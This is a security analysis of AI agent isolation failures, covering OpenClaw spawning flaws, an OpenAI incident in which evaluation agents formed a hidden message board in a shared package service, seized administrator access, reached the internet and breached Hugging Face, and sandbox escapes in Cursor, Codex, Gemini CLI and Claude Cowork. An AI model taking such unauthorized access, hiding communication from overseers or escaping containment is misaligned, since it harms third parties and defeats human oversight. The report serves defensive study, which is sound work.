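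The steering flaw would also disappear, because a leaf would have no references to its siblings unless someone passed them on, and the gateway would not have to work out whose scope applies. A compromised leaf could still persuade its parent to steer a sibling by sending a false report.

ACP is harder to secure with capabilities because the gateway, which has access to the host, starts the child on the parent's behalf. A sandboxed parent has no reference to the host, so it can't pass one to a child by any route. A capability design would therefore stop the escape only if the gateway used the parent's references for that request and none of its own. Developers would still have to build the gateway that way, but only once, not separately for each command.

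CVE-2026-32048 is the most debatable case. The operator had allowed the sandboxed agent to start another agent, and in capability terms that permission is a reference to the other agent. A strict capability system would honour it, just as a lead agent on Anthropic's Managed Agents can use GitHub through a researcher that has access. The operator had sandboxed the parent but also let it delegate to an unsandboxed agent, and OpenClaw followed the looser of these conflicting instructions. Capabilities would resolve the conflict safely only if the platform gave the child only the access its parent held. The child could then use the other agent's instructions and model without gaining that agent's access to the host.

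Capabilities would not have kept the path out of the child's prompt, because they control access and a path is plain data.

### Low, moderate, high or critical

Security databases give CVE-2026-32048 different severity ratings. Most use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 with two versions in common use.

| Who rated it | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Help, a vulnerability database | Not stated | Low |
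| OpenClaw's own advisory | 6.9 (CVSS 4.0) | Moderate |
| VulnCheck, the company that issued the CVE number | 7.7 (CVSS 4.0), 7.5 (CVSS 3.1) | High |
| The US National Vulnerability Database | 9.9 (CVSS 3.1) | Critical |

The assessors agree about what the flaw does but not about how much damage it could cause. The project scored it as causing no loss of confidential data and allowing only minor tampering, as reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25127 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026). VulnCheck, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), scored it as harder to exploit but severely damaging to confidentiality, integrity and availability. VulnCheck's view of the damage is easier to defend, since an unsandboxed OpenClaw agent may have full access to the host's files.

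The critical score of 9.9 appears in the security company Intruder's listing. On the 3.1 scale, a score above 9.8 requires the assessor to decide that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. VulnCheck decided that it does not. A sandbox is supposed to be such a boundary, so part of the gap between 7.5 and 9.9 comes from a judgement about whether a child session running on the host has crossed one.

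Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125108 Improper privilege management in OpenClaw* (2026) rates the risk as low, although the inputs to that rating include high damage to confidentiality and integrity. The inputs also include the lack of a known exploit, which may explain the rating. OSV's *GHSA-wr92-6w3g-2hwc* (2026) shows that GitHub carried two entries for the flaw for about a week, then withdrew the one rated high as a duplicate.

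A single score doesn't suit this flaw well. It matters a great deal to operators who let sandboxed agents start unsandboxed ones. Operators who never let one agent start another were not exposed, and neither were those who ran everything without a sandbox, because there was no boundary to cross.

Ratings for the other flaws vary too. The status-tool flaw scores 8.4 on the older scale and 9.2 (critical) on the newer one in OSV's *CVE-2026-32918* (2026). The steering flaw scores 8.8 and 9.3, but Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125150 Improper privilege management in OpenClaw* (2026) again rates it low. GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026) rates the ACP flaw 8. GitHub's page lists no CVE number for the ACP flaw, so an operator who tracks only CVEs could miss it. The path leak scores 4.3 or 2.3.

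None of the records for the five flaws reports an attack in the wild. In an assessment dated 24 March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-32048, and GCVE (2026) shows the same CISA assessment for the status-tool flaw, dated 30 March. In April, Cybersecurity Help knew of no public exploit for the steering flaw, and OffSeq's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* reports no known attacks that used the path leak. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because CISA made its assessments within days of each CVE's publication, and a child session started by an attacker could look like ordinary delegation in a log.

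### Trusted operators, untrusted models

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats each gateway as a single trust boundary, for one person or for a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who logs in as an operator is trusted. The document advises people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways, preferably under separate accounts or on separate machines. The project therefore closes reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway, and reports of prompt injection that don't get past a policy, login or sandbox.

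The same document describes a session key as a "routing selector, not an authorization token". The status tool therefore needed some other check for authorization, and it had none.

The five flaws count as vulnerabilities under this policy because its trust extends to operators but not to models. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an advisory about agents that could change the gateway's settings, states that the model "is not a trusted principal". A sandboxed session that starts a child session on the host crosses a boundary the operator set, regardless of who wrote the text that prompted it.

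The policy makes sense for a single owner, but it leaves a large security gap when that owner's agent reads something hostile. OpenClaw's *Session tools* explains that an unsandboxed session can by default list, read, search and message the sessions of every agent on the gateway. Session histories include unmasked tool results and credentials. In an earlier version of the manual, OpenClaw's *Session Tools*, a session could by default see only itself and the children it had started. Sandboxed sessions still have that limit by default, but unsandboxed sessions can read their transcripts. Since sandboxing is off unless the operator turns it on, a default installation does not enforce the rule against access to siblings. OpenClaw documents this as a choice, and an operator can reverse it by narrowing the visibility setting.

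For operators who do use sandboxes, the current design is stricter than the one that failed in March. An independent session that an agent creates inherits its creator's sandbox requirement, tool policy and permission mode. OpenClaw won't start an ACP child if it can't enforce a sender's special tool restrictions on the external harness. An operator can also make the sandbox mandatory for sessions that people in a certain role create. Even an administrator can't switch it off for those sessions, and if the container fails to start, the work stops instead of moving to the host.

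OpenClaw's *docs(security): document sessions_spawn sandbox=require hardening* recommends denying agents the spawning tool unless they need it and limiting the agents they can start to a short list. If delegated work has to stay in a sandbox, the parent should request one explicitly, and OpenClaw will then reject a child that would run without one.

Each agent on a gateway has its own credential store, but OpenClaw also lets agents read credentials from the main agent's store.

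## OpenAI's evaluation agents: one credential shared by many sandboxes

OpenAI designed its research platform so that many sandboxes held the same credential for a service. Between May and July 2026, agents used that service to leave each other notes, gained administrator access to it, and finally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public.

OpenAI published a technical report on these events on 26 August. The agents were trying to complete training tasks and pass tests, mainly in ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the safeguards in its public products. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, did most of the damage. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took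 part, and no outside attacker was involved.

### Separate containers around one package service

Each run had its own container, where the agent could have a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Some workloads had no internet access, while others could fetch web pages through a central cache.

Many tasks need packages from the internet. OpenAI didn't want containers to contact public package registries directly, so it had them get packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could go online to fetch the packages. This reduced the containers' direct contact with the internet and made installation more reliable.

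Containers needed a credential to use Artifactory, and many workloads received the same one. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential in its timeline, but agents could write files with it.

### From a note to an administrator account

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring Artifactory found similar notes and began to write their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents didn't have to exploit any flaw to create it, because the shared credential already let them write to Artifactory.

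By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them send internet requests through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access around that time. But the leaders who handled an outage in July still did not know about the board.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. They started with the shared credential and exploited a previously unknown flaw, in which Artifactory failed to check a token properly before renewing it. They then created their own administrator accounts. Over the following days they ran commands inside the service and posted credentials and results on the board.

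A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed token function and started a rebuilt Artifactory, whose message board was empty. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

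Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. They had written messages in files on the old board, but now they created folders and used the folder names as messages. OpenAI's shorter account adds that these requests were unauthenticated, so removing the shared credential did not block them.

OpenAI's later report suggests that the responders made the July repairs mainly to close the route to administrator access, because their leaders did not know about the message board. Fortune (2026) had described the repairs as an attempt to stop the agents from posting messages. Rebuilding the service could not undo what the research model had learned. The model had trained during the weeks when Artifactory provided a message board and a way onto the internet, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of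 improvised channels.

### Hugging Face and the leftover key

The intrusion into Hugging Face relied on other people's credentials. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents used exposed tokens and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing to read secrets from a production worker (one of the programs that process datasets) and later to run commands on such workers.

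Within 13 hours of running code on a single worker, agents had administrator or host-level access in several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services. By 13 July they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's own timeline, reports a total of roughly 17,600 recorded actions and about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

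Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in accounts connected with Artifactory. The following day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The companies then realised they were investigating the same incident.

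Agents had meanwhile regained administrator access to Artifactory. On 13 July, they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, in a separate run, found key material and code for making tokens in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read. They made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Agents also reached OpenAI's cloud systems that day and read 956 secrets from the service that stores them.

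### Why the containers did not isolate the sessions

The containers isolated each session's code, but any session that could reach Artifactory could read what other sessions had written there, so all of these sessions were connected. Miller's rule that "only connectivity begets connectivity" could not keep the sessions apart, because they were connected from the start.

To prevent the notes, OpenAI would have had to remove the permission to write to the shared storage, or give each run a private area that no other run could read. The notes would have worked just as well if each sandbox had its own token with permission to write to the same storage. Separate tokens would still have let responders see which run wrote a note and cut off that run alone. A credential broker would have kept agents from copying the token, but they could still have used the broker to write notes.

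Artifactory was also a confused deputy. It had internet access so that it could fetch packages, and agents got it to use that access for their own requests. On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through Artifactory, because the controls covered only the connections that a sandbox could make itself.

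Artifactory could also carry code from one sandbox to another. Beginning on 9 July, an evaluation workload got Artifactory to store the agent's container image under the name of a trusted image. Any workload that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the agent's version, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. The workloads held no capability for the trusted image, so they had to request it by name, and Artifactory controlled which image that name returned.

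Runs at different times weren't isolated from each other either, because Artifactory kept what a run stored after the run ended. The agents that found the signing key on 19 July could do so even if the agents that left it there had already finished.

### Which steps depended on credentials

The table shows how a stricter design would affect each step. In that design, every workload has its own credential and can use it only to fetch the packages it needs.

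| Date | Step | What it depended on | Would OpenAI's stricter credentials have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents leave notes | Permission to write, from the shared credential | Yes |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | A flaw in Artifactory | Probably not |
| 26 June | Agents become administrators | The shared credential and an unknown flaw | Uncertain |
| 8 July | The notes return | Artifactory accepted writes without a credential | No |
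| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again | Further flaws in Artifactory | No |
| 10 July | Agents share 14 Hugging Face tokens | Tokens that users had exposed in public | No |
| 11 July | Agents run code at Hugging Face | Exposed tokens and unknown flaws | No |
| 11–13 July | Agents spread through Hugging Face | Credentials they found on its workers | No, but narrower credentials at Hugging Face would have limited it |
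| 13 July | Agents steal Artifactory's signing key | An unknown flaw | No |
| 19 July | Other agents reuse the key | Leftover files and a key that still worked | No |

Only the first step is a clear yes. It matters more than one row in ten suggests, because the board let agents share each later discovery. But the intrusion might still have succeeded without it. On 9 July, for example, two agents independently gained control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes.

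The step on 26 June is uncertain because the flaw turned an ordinary credential into an administrator's. The agents first used the shared credential to get a renewable token. A credential without renewal rights would probably have blocked that route, but a separate credential with those rights might have worked just as well for them.

The return of the notes on 8 July is the hardest case of sharing to prevent with better tokens, because Artifactory also accepted requests without a token. After OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, an agent could still create folders with only network access to Artifactory. This is another form of ambient authority, based on where a program runs. On 9 July, Artifactory issued tokens valid for a year to agents that had not logged in, although the agents later tried and failed to turn these into administrator access.

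Narrow token scopes do not protect against a stolen signing key, because whoever holds the key can issue tokens with any scope. OpenAI would have had to replace the key to stop the reuse on 19 July, but it did not yet know that agents had stolen it.

After breaking into Hugging Face's systems, an agent with narrowly scoped credentials got much less access than one with broader credentials. The agent with broader credentials used a compromised worker's token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to clusters. That secret let it list about 54 destinations and gave it administrator-equivalent access to view one cluster. A GPT-5.6 agent on a different worker obtained temporary credentials that covered only one machine and its workload. When it tried to list the wider cluster or read its secrets, the cluster denied the requests.

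The board also let other agents use what one agent had stolen. A GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. It did not have to break into the worker that the credential came from, because a bearer token works for anyone who holds it.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages. OpenAI then required a virtual-machine sandbox for every workload in the affected environment and initially blocked all outbound network access. It cut off access to Artifactory and later removed the service from the environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

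Removing Artifactory dealt with both the flaws and the sharing, but it also cut off the packages Artifactory supplied. Under the longer-term plan in the technical report, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any other service that high-risk workloads can still reach. It is also putting two independent layers of network control around those workloads. The workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, and access through Artifactory would have broken that rule.

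OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) adds that the company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges (access that a program or person has all the time). OpenAI designed the new controls so that a single compromised workload or service could not open a path to the internet on its own. Neither document describes a scheme for giving each workload its own narrow credential. OpenAI lists least privilege among the security fundamentals, but most of its specific changes concern networks, sandboxes and monitoring.

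The monitoring changes address the mistake of 27 June, when on-call staff let the run continue although they knew the activity was real. Automated monitors now examine the models' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation knowing what to look for.

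*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September another agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours. OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In the summer, eight days passed between the first alert and the shutdown of Artifactory.

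OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has got online, the job stops without waiting for a person to decide. This is a much firmer barrier to the internet than the one in July, though an offline network can still contain a service that lets sandboxes exchange messages.

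Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the vulnerable dataset-processing paths that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. The company also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. Stricter admission controls now limit what can start on its clusters.

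Replacing a credential makes the stolen copy useless, but the new one may grant just as much access. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* lists long-lived credentials and excessive privileges among the weaknesses that the agents combined. It also reports that Hugging Face has restricted access between its trust zones, the parts of its network with different levels of trust. That restriction does more than a new credential to limit the next intruder, who should find it harder to use a dataset worker's token to reach the rest of the company.

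### An ordinary failure or a more capable model

Some commentators see an isolation failure familiar to security teams. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents did not need access to a caching proxy. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that explanations based only on the model are weak, because tools, identity and other software surround the model.

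Much of the incident fits this view. OpenAI gave agents permission to write when they only needed to read packages, and the rebuilt Artifactory accepted anonymous writes. Staff saw warning signs in May and June but did not stop the runs. On 19 July, agents gained control of one of OpenAI's machines through a publicly known Linux flaw. Keirstead's objection goes a little too far because some tasks did need packages or web pages, though they did not need a shared place to write.

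OpenAI puts more weight on what the models could do. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and argues that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. The agents found flaws that the software's developers had missed. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for one version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different internal model that spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox, where earlier models had given up.

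Persistence and circumstances mattered as well as skill. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Many already had the hidden answer but wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score.

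The set-up around the model also made a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, agents with the instructions and harness from OpenAI's Codex product tried to compromise infrastructure less than 1% as often as agents with the lighter evaluation set-up. But a platform that runs millions of sessions can't rely on a low rate alone, particularly if one session can leave its discoveries for the others.

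The link between the sandboxes was an ordinary failure, because it takes little skill to leave a note in storage that everyone can read and write. The later escapes depended much more on the models' ability to find new flaws. In May, OpenAI could have removed the write permission without knowing about any of those flaws, so the link was easier to prevent than the escapes. But removing it would not have made the sandboxes secure against these models. By October, OpenAI had moved training into offline environments and set its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to communicate across isolated tasks, escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

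## Cursor, Codex and Claude Cowork: what a sandbox leaves connected to the host

OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but could all write to one storage service. A coding agent on a developer's computer is similarly connected to the rest of the machine, called the host, through the project folder. The sandbox usually lets the agent write anywhere in that folder and protects everything outside it. But the developer's editor, its extensions and Git read the same folder from outside the sandbox, and some files there contain commands for them to run.

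An agent can therefore cause a command to run on the host without breaking out of its sandbox. It writes a file it is allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acts on that file with the developer's full access.

### Seven findings in four products

In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published seven ways to cross this kind of boundary, which its researchers had found and reproduced over several months. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists findings in Cursor (a code editor built for programming with AI), OpenAI's Codex, and two Google products, the command-line agent Gemini CLI and the code editor Antigravity. An attacker could start by placing a prompt injection in a project's documentation, a bug report or a dependency.

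| Product | Kind of cause | What went wrong | Outcome by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Project settings that act as code | An extension outside the sandbox ran a program that the agent could change | Fixed |
| Cursor | Project settings that act as code | The sandbox's rules did not cover every place where Git reads its settings | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Project settings that act as code | Cursor ran commands from project settings without separate approval | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
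| Antigravity | Project settings that act as code | The host ran a task that the agent had written | Severity lowered |
| Antigravity | A list of forbidden operations | The macOS sandbox allowed whatever its authors had not blocked | Severity lowered |
| Codex | Commands approved by name | A command on the safe list could do more than its name suggested | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | A privileged service on the host | The agents could reach Docker's background service | Fixed |

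The Codex flaw came from a list of Git commands that could run without approval. One command on the list normally just displays information, but with certain arguments it could make changes, and Codex checked only the command's name. According to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, OpenAI paid the researchers a bounty for the report. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy has to account for the whole command, including its arguments, the folder it runs in, the settings it loads and its side effects.

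Antigravity's macOS sandbox had a different weakness because it allowed everything by default. Such a sandbox has to block each dangerous operating system feature individually, and missing one can be enough for an escape. Cohen and colleagues recommend denying everything first and then allowing what the agent needs.

Docker runs containers through a background service with high privileges. Three of the products restricted the agent but let it reach this service, so the agent could use it to take actions on the host that the sandbox would have blocked. OpenAI's agents had gained internet access through Artifactory in much the same way. Neither the Docker finding nor the macOS one depends on a trusted program later using a file, so even perfect control over files would not have prevented them.

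The best-documented of the seven is CVE-2026-48124. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* describes how Cursor could run hooks (commands that start automatically at a set point in an agent's work) without asking the user specifically about them. The hooks could come from a malicious project or from a file the agent had created. They ran with the user's access and could keep working from one turn of the conversation to the next. *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists a severity of 8.5 out of 10 and a publication date of 15 June, five weeks before Pillar's series.

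These hooks used the settings format of Claude, another company's product, so protecting Cursor's own settings would not have been enough. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) reports Johann Rehberger's finding that an attacker could trick one coding agent into changing the settings of another on the same machine, loosening the second agent's restrictions.

People who share a computer can have the same problem. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), in *CVE-2026-35603*, found that Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI trusted a Windows settings folder that any user of the machine could write to. A user with few privileges could use it to run commands in another user's session, even an administrator's. The vendors' responses differed widely, and Kalendarov and colleagues describe Anthropic's as the most responsible.

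### Claude Cowork and the shared disk

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Its local version runs code in a Linux virtual machine, which should be a stronger barrier than the sandboxes above because a virtual machine has its own kernel (the core of an operating system). Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the virtual machine contained the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible".

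On 23 July Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, an escape from Claude Cowork's virtual machine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the virtual machine on a Mac had a writable connection to the host's whole file system. Only root, the virtual machine's administrator account, could use this connection, and the agent's code ran under an ordinary account. But a flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let an ordinary account become root.

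The researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac, and no permission prompt appeared. It could reach anything the logged-in user could, including cloud credentials and the SSH keys for logging in to other machines. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users ran local sessions and were exposed.

Anthropic's description matches what the ordinary account could see, but not what the virtual machine was connected to. Anthropic had also kept Cowork's credentials outside the virtual machine, in the Mac's keychain, but this did not protect other credentials that users had stored in files on the same Mac.

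TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that the kernel flaw already had a fix by mid-June. An updated kernel would have closed this route, but the disk would still have been connected, so another flaw that gave an ordinary account root access could have exposed it again. Accomplish AI mainly suggested sharing only the folders the user had connected, so that an agent with root access could reach no other files on the host. It also suggested making the shared disk read-only. This is weaker protection, because the agent could no longer change the host's files but could still use root access to read the user's keys.

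Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran sessions in the cloud by default, which keeps them away from the user's Mac. TechRadar calls this a partial mitigation, since people who chose to run Cowork locally were still exposed unless they hardened the set-up themselves, for example by turning off certain kernel features. Hardening is a lot to ask of Cowork's users. Anthropic had chosen a virtual machine for them because it didn't expect them to be able to judge shell commands.

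### What permission to write a file amounts to

A session's permissions show which files it can write, but its authority also includes whatever other programs do because of those files. Cohen and colleagues similarly include "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts" in an agent's "blast radius", the damage it can do.

The hostile package in the earlier release example could reach a developer's computer without any change to the testing session's permissions. Suppose a developer opens the session's copy of the code in an editor to find out why a test failed, and an extension runs a program from that copy. The package can then act on the developer's computer, with the developer's network connection and tokens, even though the session seemed able to do little more than damage its own copy and send a false report.

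To work out what a session can cause, someone has to find which programs act on each file the session can write. Those programs can write files too, which may influence other programs, so the search has to continue until nothing new turns up. Few developers could do this for their own laptop, where installing an extension may change the answer.

Network permissions can mislead in the same way. Cowork's network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to a stranger's Anthropic account, because the filter checked only the traffic's destination. Anthropic now regards each address that a filter allows as a "capability grant" covering every function available there. It fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

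Object-capability rules would have prevented SharedRoot as Accomplish AI found it. When a user picks a folder, that choice can serve as the grant, and the virtual machine receives a reference to only that folder on the disk. An agent that became root inside the virtual machine wouldn't gain any more references. The same applies to the Docker finding, since an agent without a reference to Docker's service could not contact it.

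Project settings are a harder case. The agent has a good reason to write in the project folder, and the editor has a good reason to read it and to use the developer's other files. Nobody has shared a reference they should have kept, so this is one of the confused deputy attacks that capabilities do not stop.

A better approach is to reduce the editor's access when it acts on the agent's files. Cohen and colleagues recommend that programs started from project settings run under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. A program started by a hostile setting could then do no more than the agent could. They also recommend recording whether the user, the original repository or the agent created each file, which is a simple form of the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues propose.

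### The cost of a stricter boundary

The strictest rule, forbidding an agent to write any file that a program on the host might act on, would interfere with work that developers use agents for. Project settings tell a computer how to build, test and start the software, so an agent that couldn't edit them would have trouble repairing a broken build or setting up a new test. The rule would also cover ordinary source code, because the developer will eventually run it.

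Cohen and colleagues suggest a milder rule, which is to ask the user before the agent changes anything the host runs automatically. But people stop reading prompts when they see too many. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, and every new exception adds some back. Asking only about the few kinds of settings that start programs on the host seems worth the interruption, but the sandbox's developers have to know what those kinds are. Cursor's path rules missed some of Git's settings because its developers didn't know all of them.

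Anthropic found with Cowork that running everything inside the sandbox causes practical problems. The first version put the whole agent in the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside, which it considers a minimal loss of security. It moved local MCP servers out too, partly because some must work with databases and other programs on the host. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

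AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) announces that ai-jail, a sandbox for coding agents, now blocks Docker by default, although several of the author's own projects need it. Users can turn Docker back on for a project, and ai-jail then warns them that this amounts to giving the agent root access to the host. Most projects get the safer setting without losing anything. In projects that need Docker, the agent has as much power as before, but the user knows about it.

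Moving the agent to another computer, as Cowork now does by default, protects the host while the agent works. The risk returns if someone copies the finished project to a laptop and opens it there. Cohen and colleagues point out that a company can log what happens when a shared build server runs an agent's work. On a laptop, they add, a trusted program may act on a new file almost immediately, with no record of the connection. Pillar sells a product that monitors this step, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but its seven findings support the point.

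### Where vendors say their responsibility ends

Google classed the two Antigravity findings as "other valid security vulnerabilities" but lowered their severity, because an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusted a repository with hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either one.

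An attack that requires a developer's trust is less likely than one that works on any machine connected to the internet. But developers open strangers' code every day, and a trustworthy repository can still contain a hostile dependency. A session can also become compromised without an attacker, as happened with OpenAI's agents, and avoiding malicious repositories would not prevent that. A sandbox should still contain the agent when someone makes an ordinary mistake about what to trust.

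Anthropic has rejected some reports outright. The security company Armadin reported a way to take control of Cowork's virtual machine on Windows, and Anthropic replied that the attacker would already need to be running code on the host, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). For containment, this is a good answer, because a session that can run code on the host is already outside the sandbox. It would not apply to SharedRoot, where the agent started inside the virtual machine.

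Anthropic's answer to another report, GhostApproval, is less convincing. The security company Wiz found that coding assistants from six vendors could ask a developer to approve an edit while showing only a harmless file name, which hid what the edit would really change. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the problem, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged it but had not released a fix by the time of publication. Anthropic argued that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision, and called the case "outside our threat model".

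A vendor can reasonably hold users to decisions they understood. Here the user agreed to the edit shown in the prompt, but a different edit took place. Only the vendor can make the prompt accurate, because the vendor writes it.

Trust in a folder is similarly limited, because the user agrees to trust the files in it at that moment, and the agent may spend the next several hours changing them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project, and fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer. Anthropic therefore accepts responsibility for what happens before that answer and leaves much of what follows to the user.

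## Anthropic's Managed Agents and Docker Sandboxes: keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Anthropic kept Claude Cowork's own credentials outside the virtual machine that ran the agent's code. Its hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, does the same with customers' credentials. A credential broker outside the sandbox holds the real key and makes requests for the session, so the agent can use an account without having a key to copy. Docker, Vercel and Cloudflare have built similar brokers for their sandboxes.

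### From one container to separate parts

The first version of Managed Agents put the harness, the session log, the sandbox and the credentials in one container. This was easy to build, because the agent could edit files directly and Anthropic had no connections between services to design. But if the container failed, the session was lost. To find out why it had failed, an engineer had to open a shell inside a container that often held a customer's data.

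It was also insecure, because the code Claude wrote ran in the same environment as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read that environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Strict limits on the first session would not have prevented this, because the new sessions would not have inherited them.

In the design that Anthropic described in April 2026, the parts are separate:

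- The harness runs outside the sandbox and treats it like any other tool. It sends a tool name and an input, and gets text back.
- The session log has its own storage. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.
- The sandbox is disposable. If it fails, Claude receives an error and can ask for another.

The change also made the service faster, because Claude can start work before a container exists. The median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%.

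Anthropic then had to let the agent use accounts without giving it their tokens, which it did in two ways. For a code repository, it uses the access token during sandbox setup to clone the repository and connect the clone to the original. The agent can then pull and push changes without handling the token. Tokens for other services stay in a vault. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy takes the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service, so the harness never has the credential either.

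Git normally stores the address of the original repository, including any token in it, in a plain file that code in the sandbox could read. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox could not reach the tokens, but did not explain how the repository method dealt with that file. This omission mattered less by June. In Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), GitHub tokens are stored in the vault with the others, and the proxy decrypts them only when a request needs them.

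### Whether a narrow token would be enough

Anthropic rejected the simpler fix of leaving a token in the sandbox and narrowing its scope. It argues that any choice of scope relies on a guess about how little Claude could do with restricted access, and that this guess becomes less safe as Claude gets more capable.

The OpenAI incident partly supports this, because an unknown flaw gave the shared credential administrator access, and whoever set its scope could not have planned for that. But at Hugging Face, narrow credentials kept one agent out of the wider cluster.

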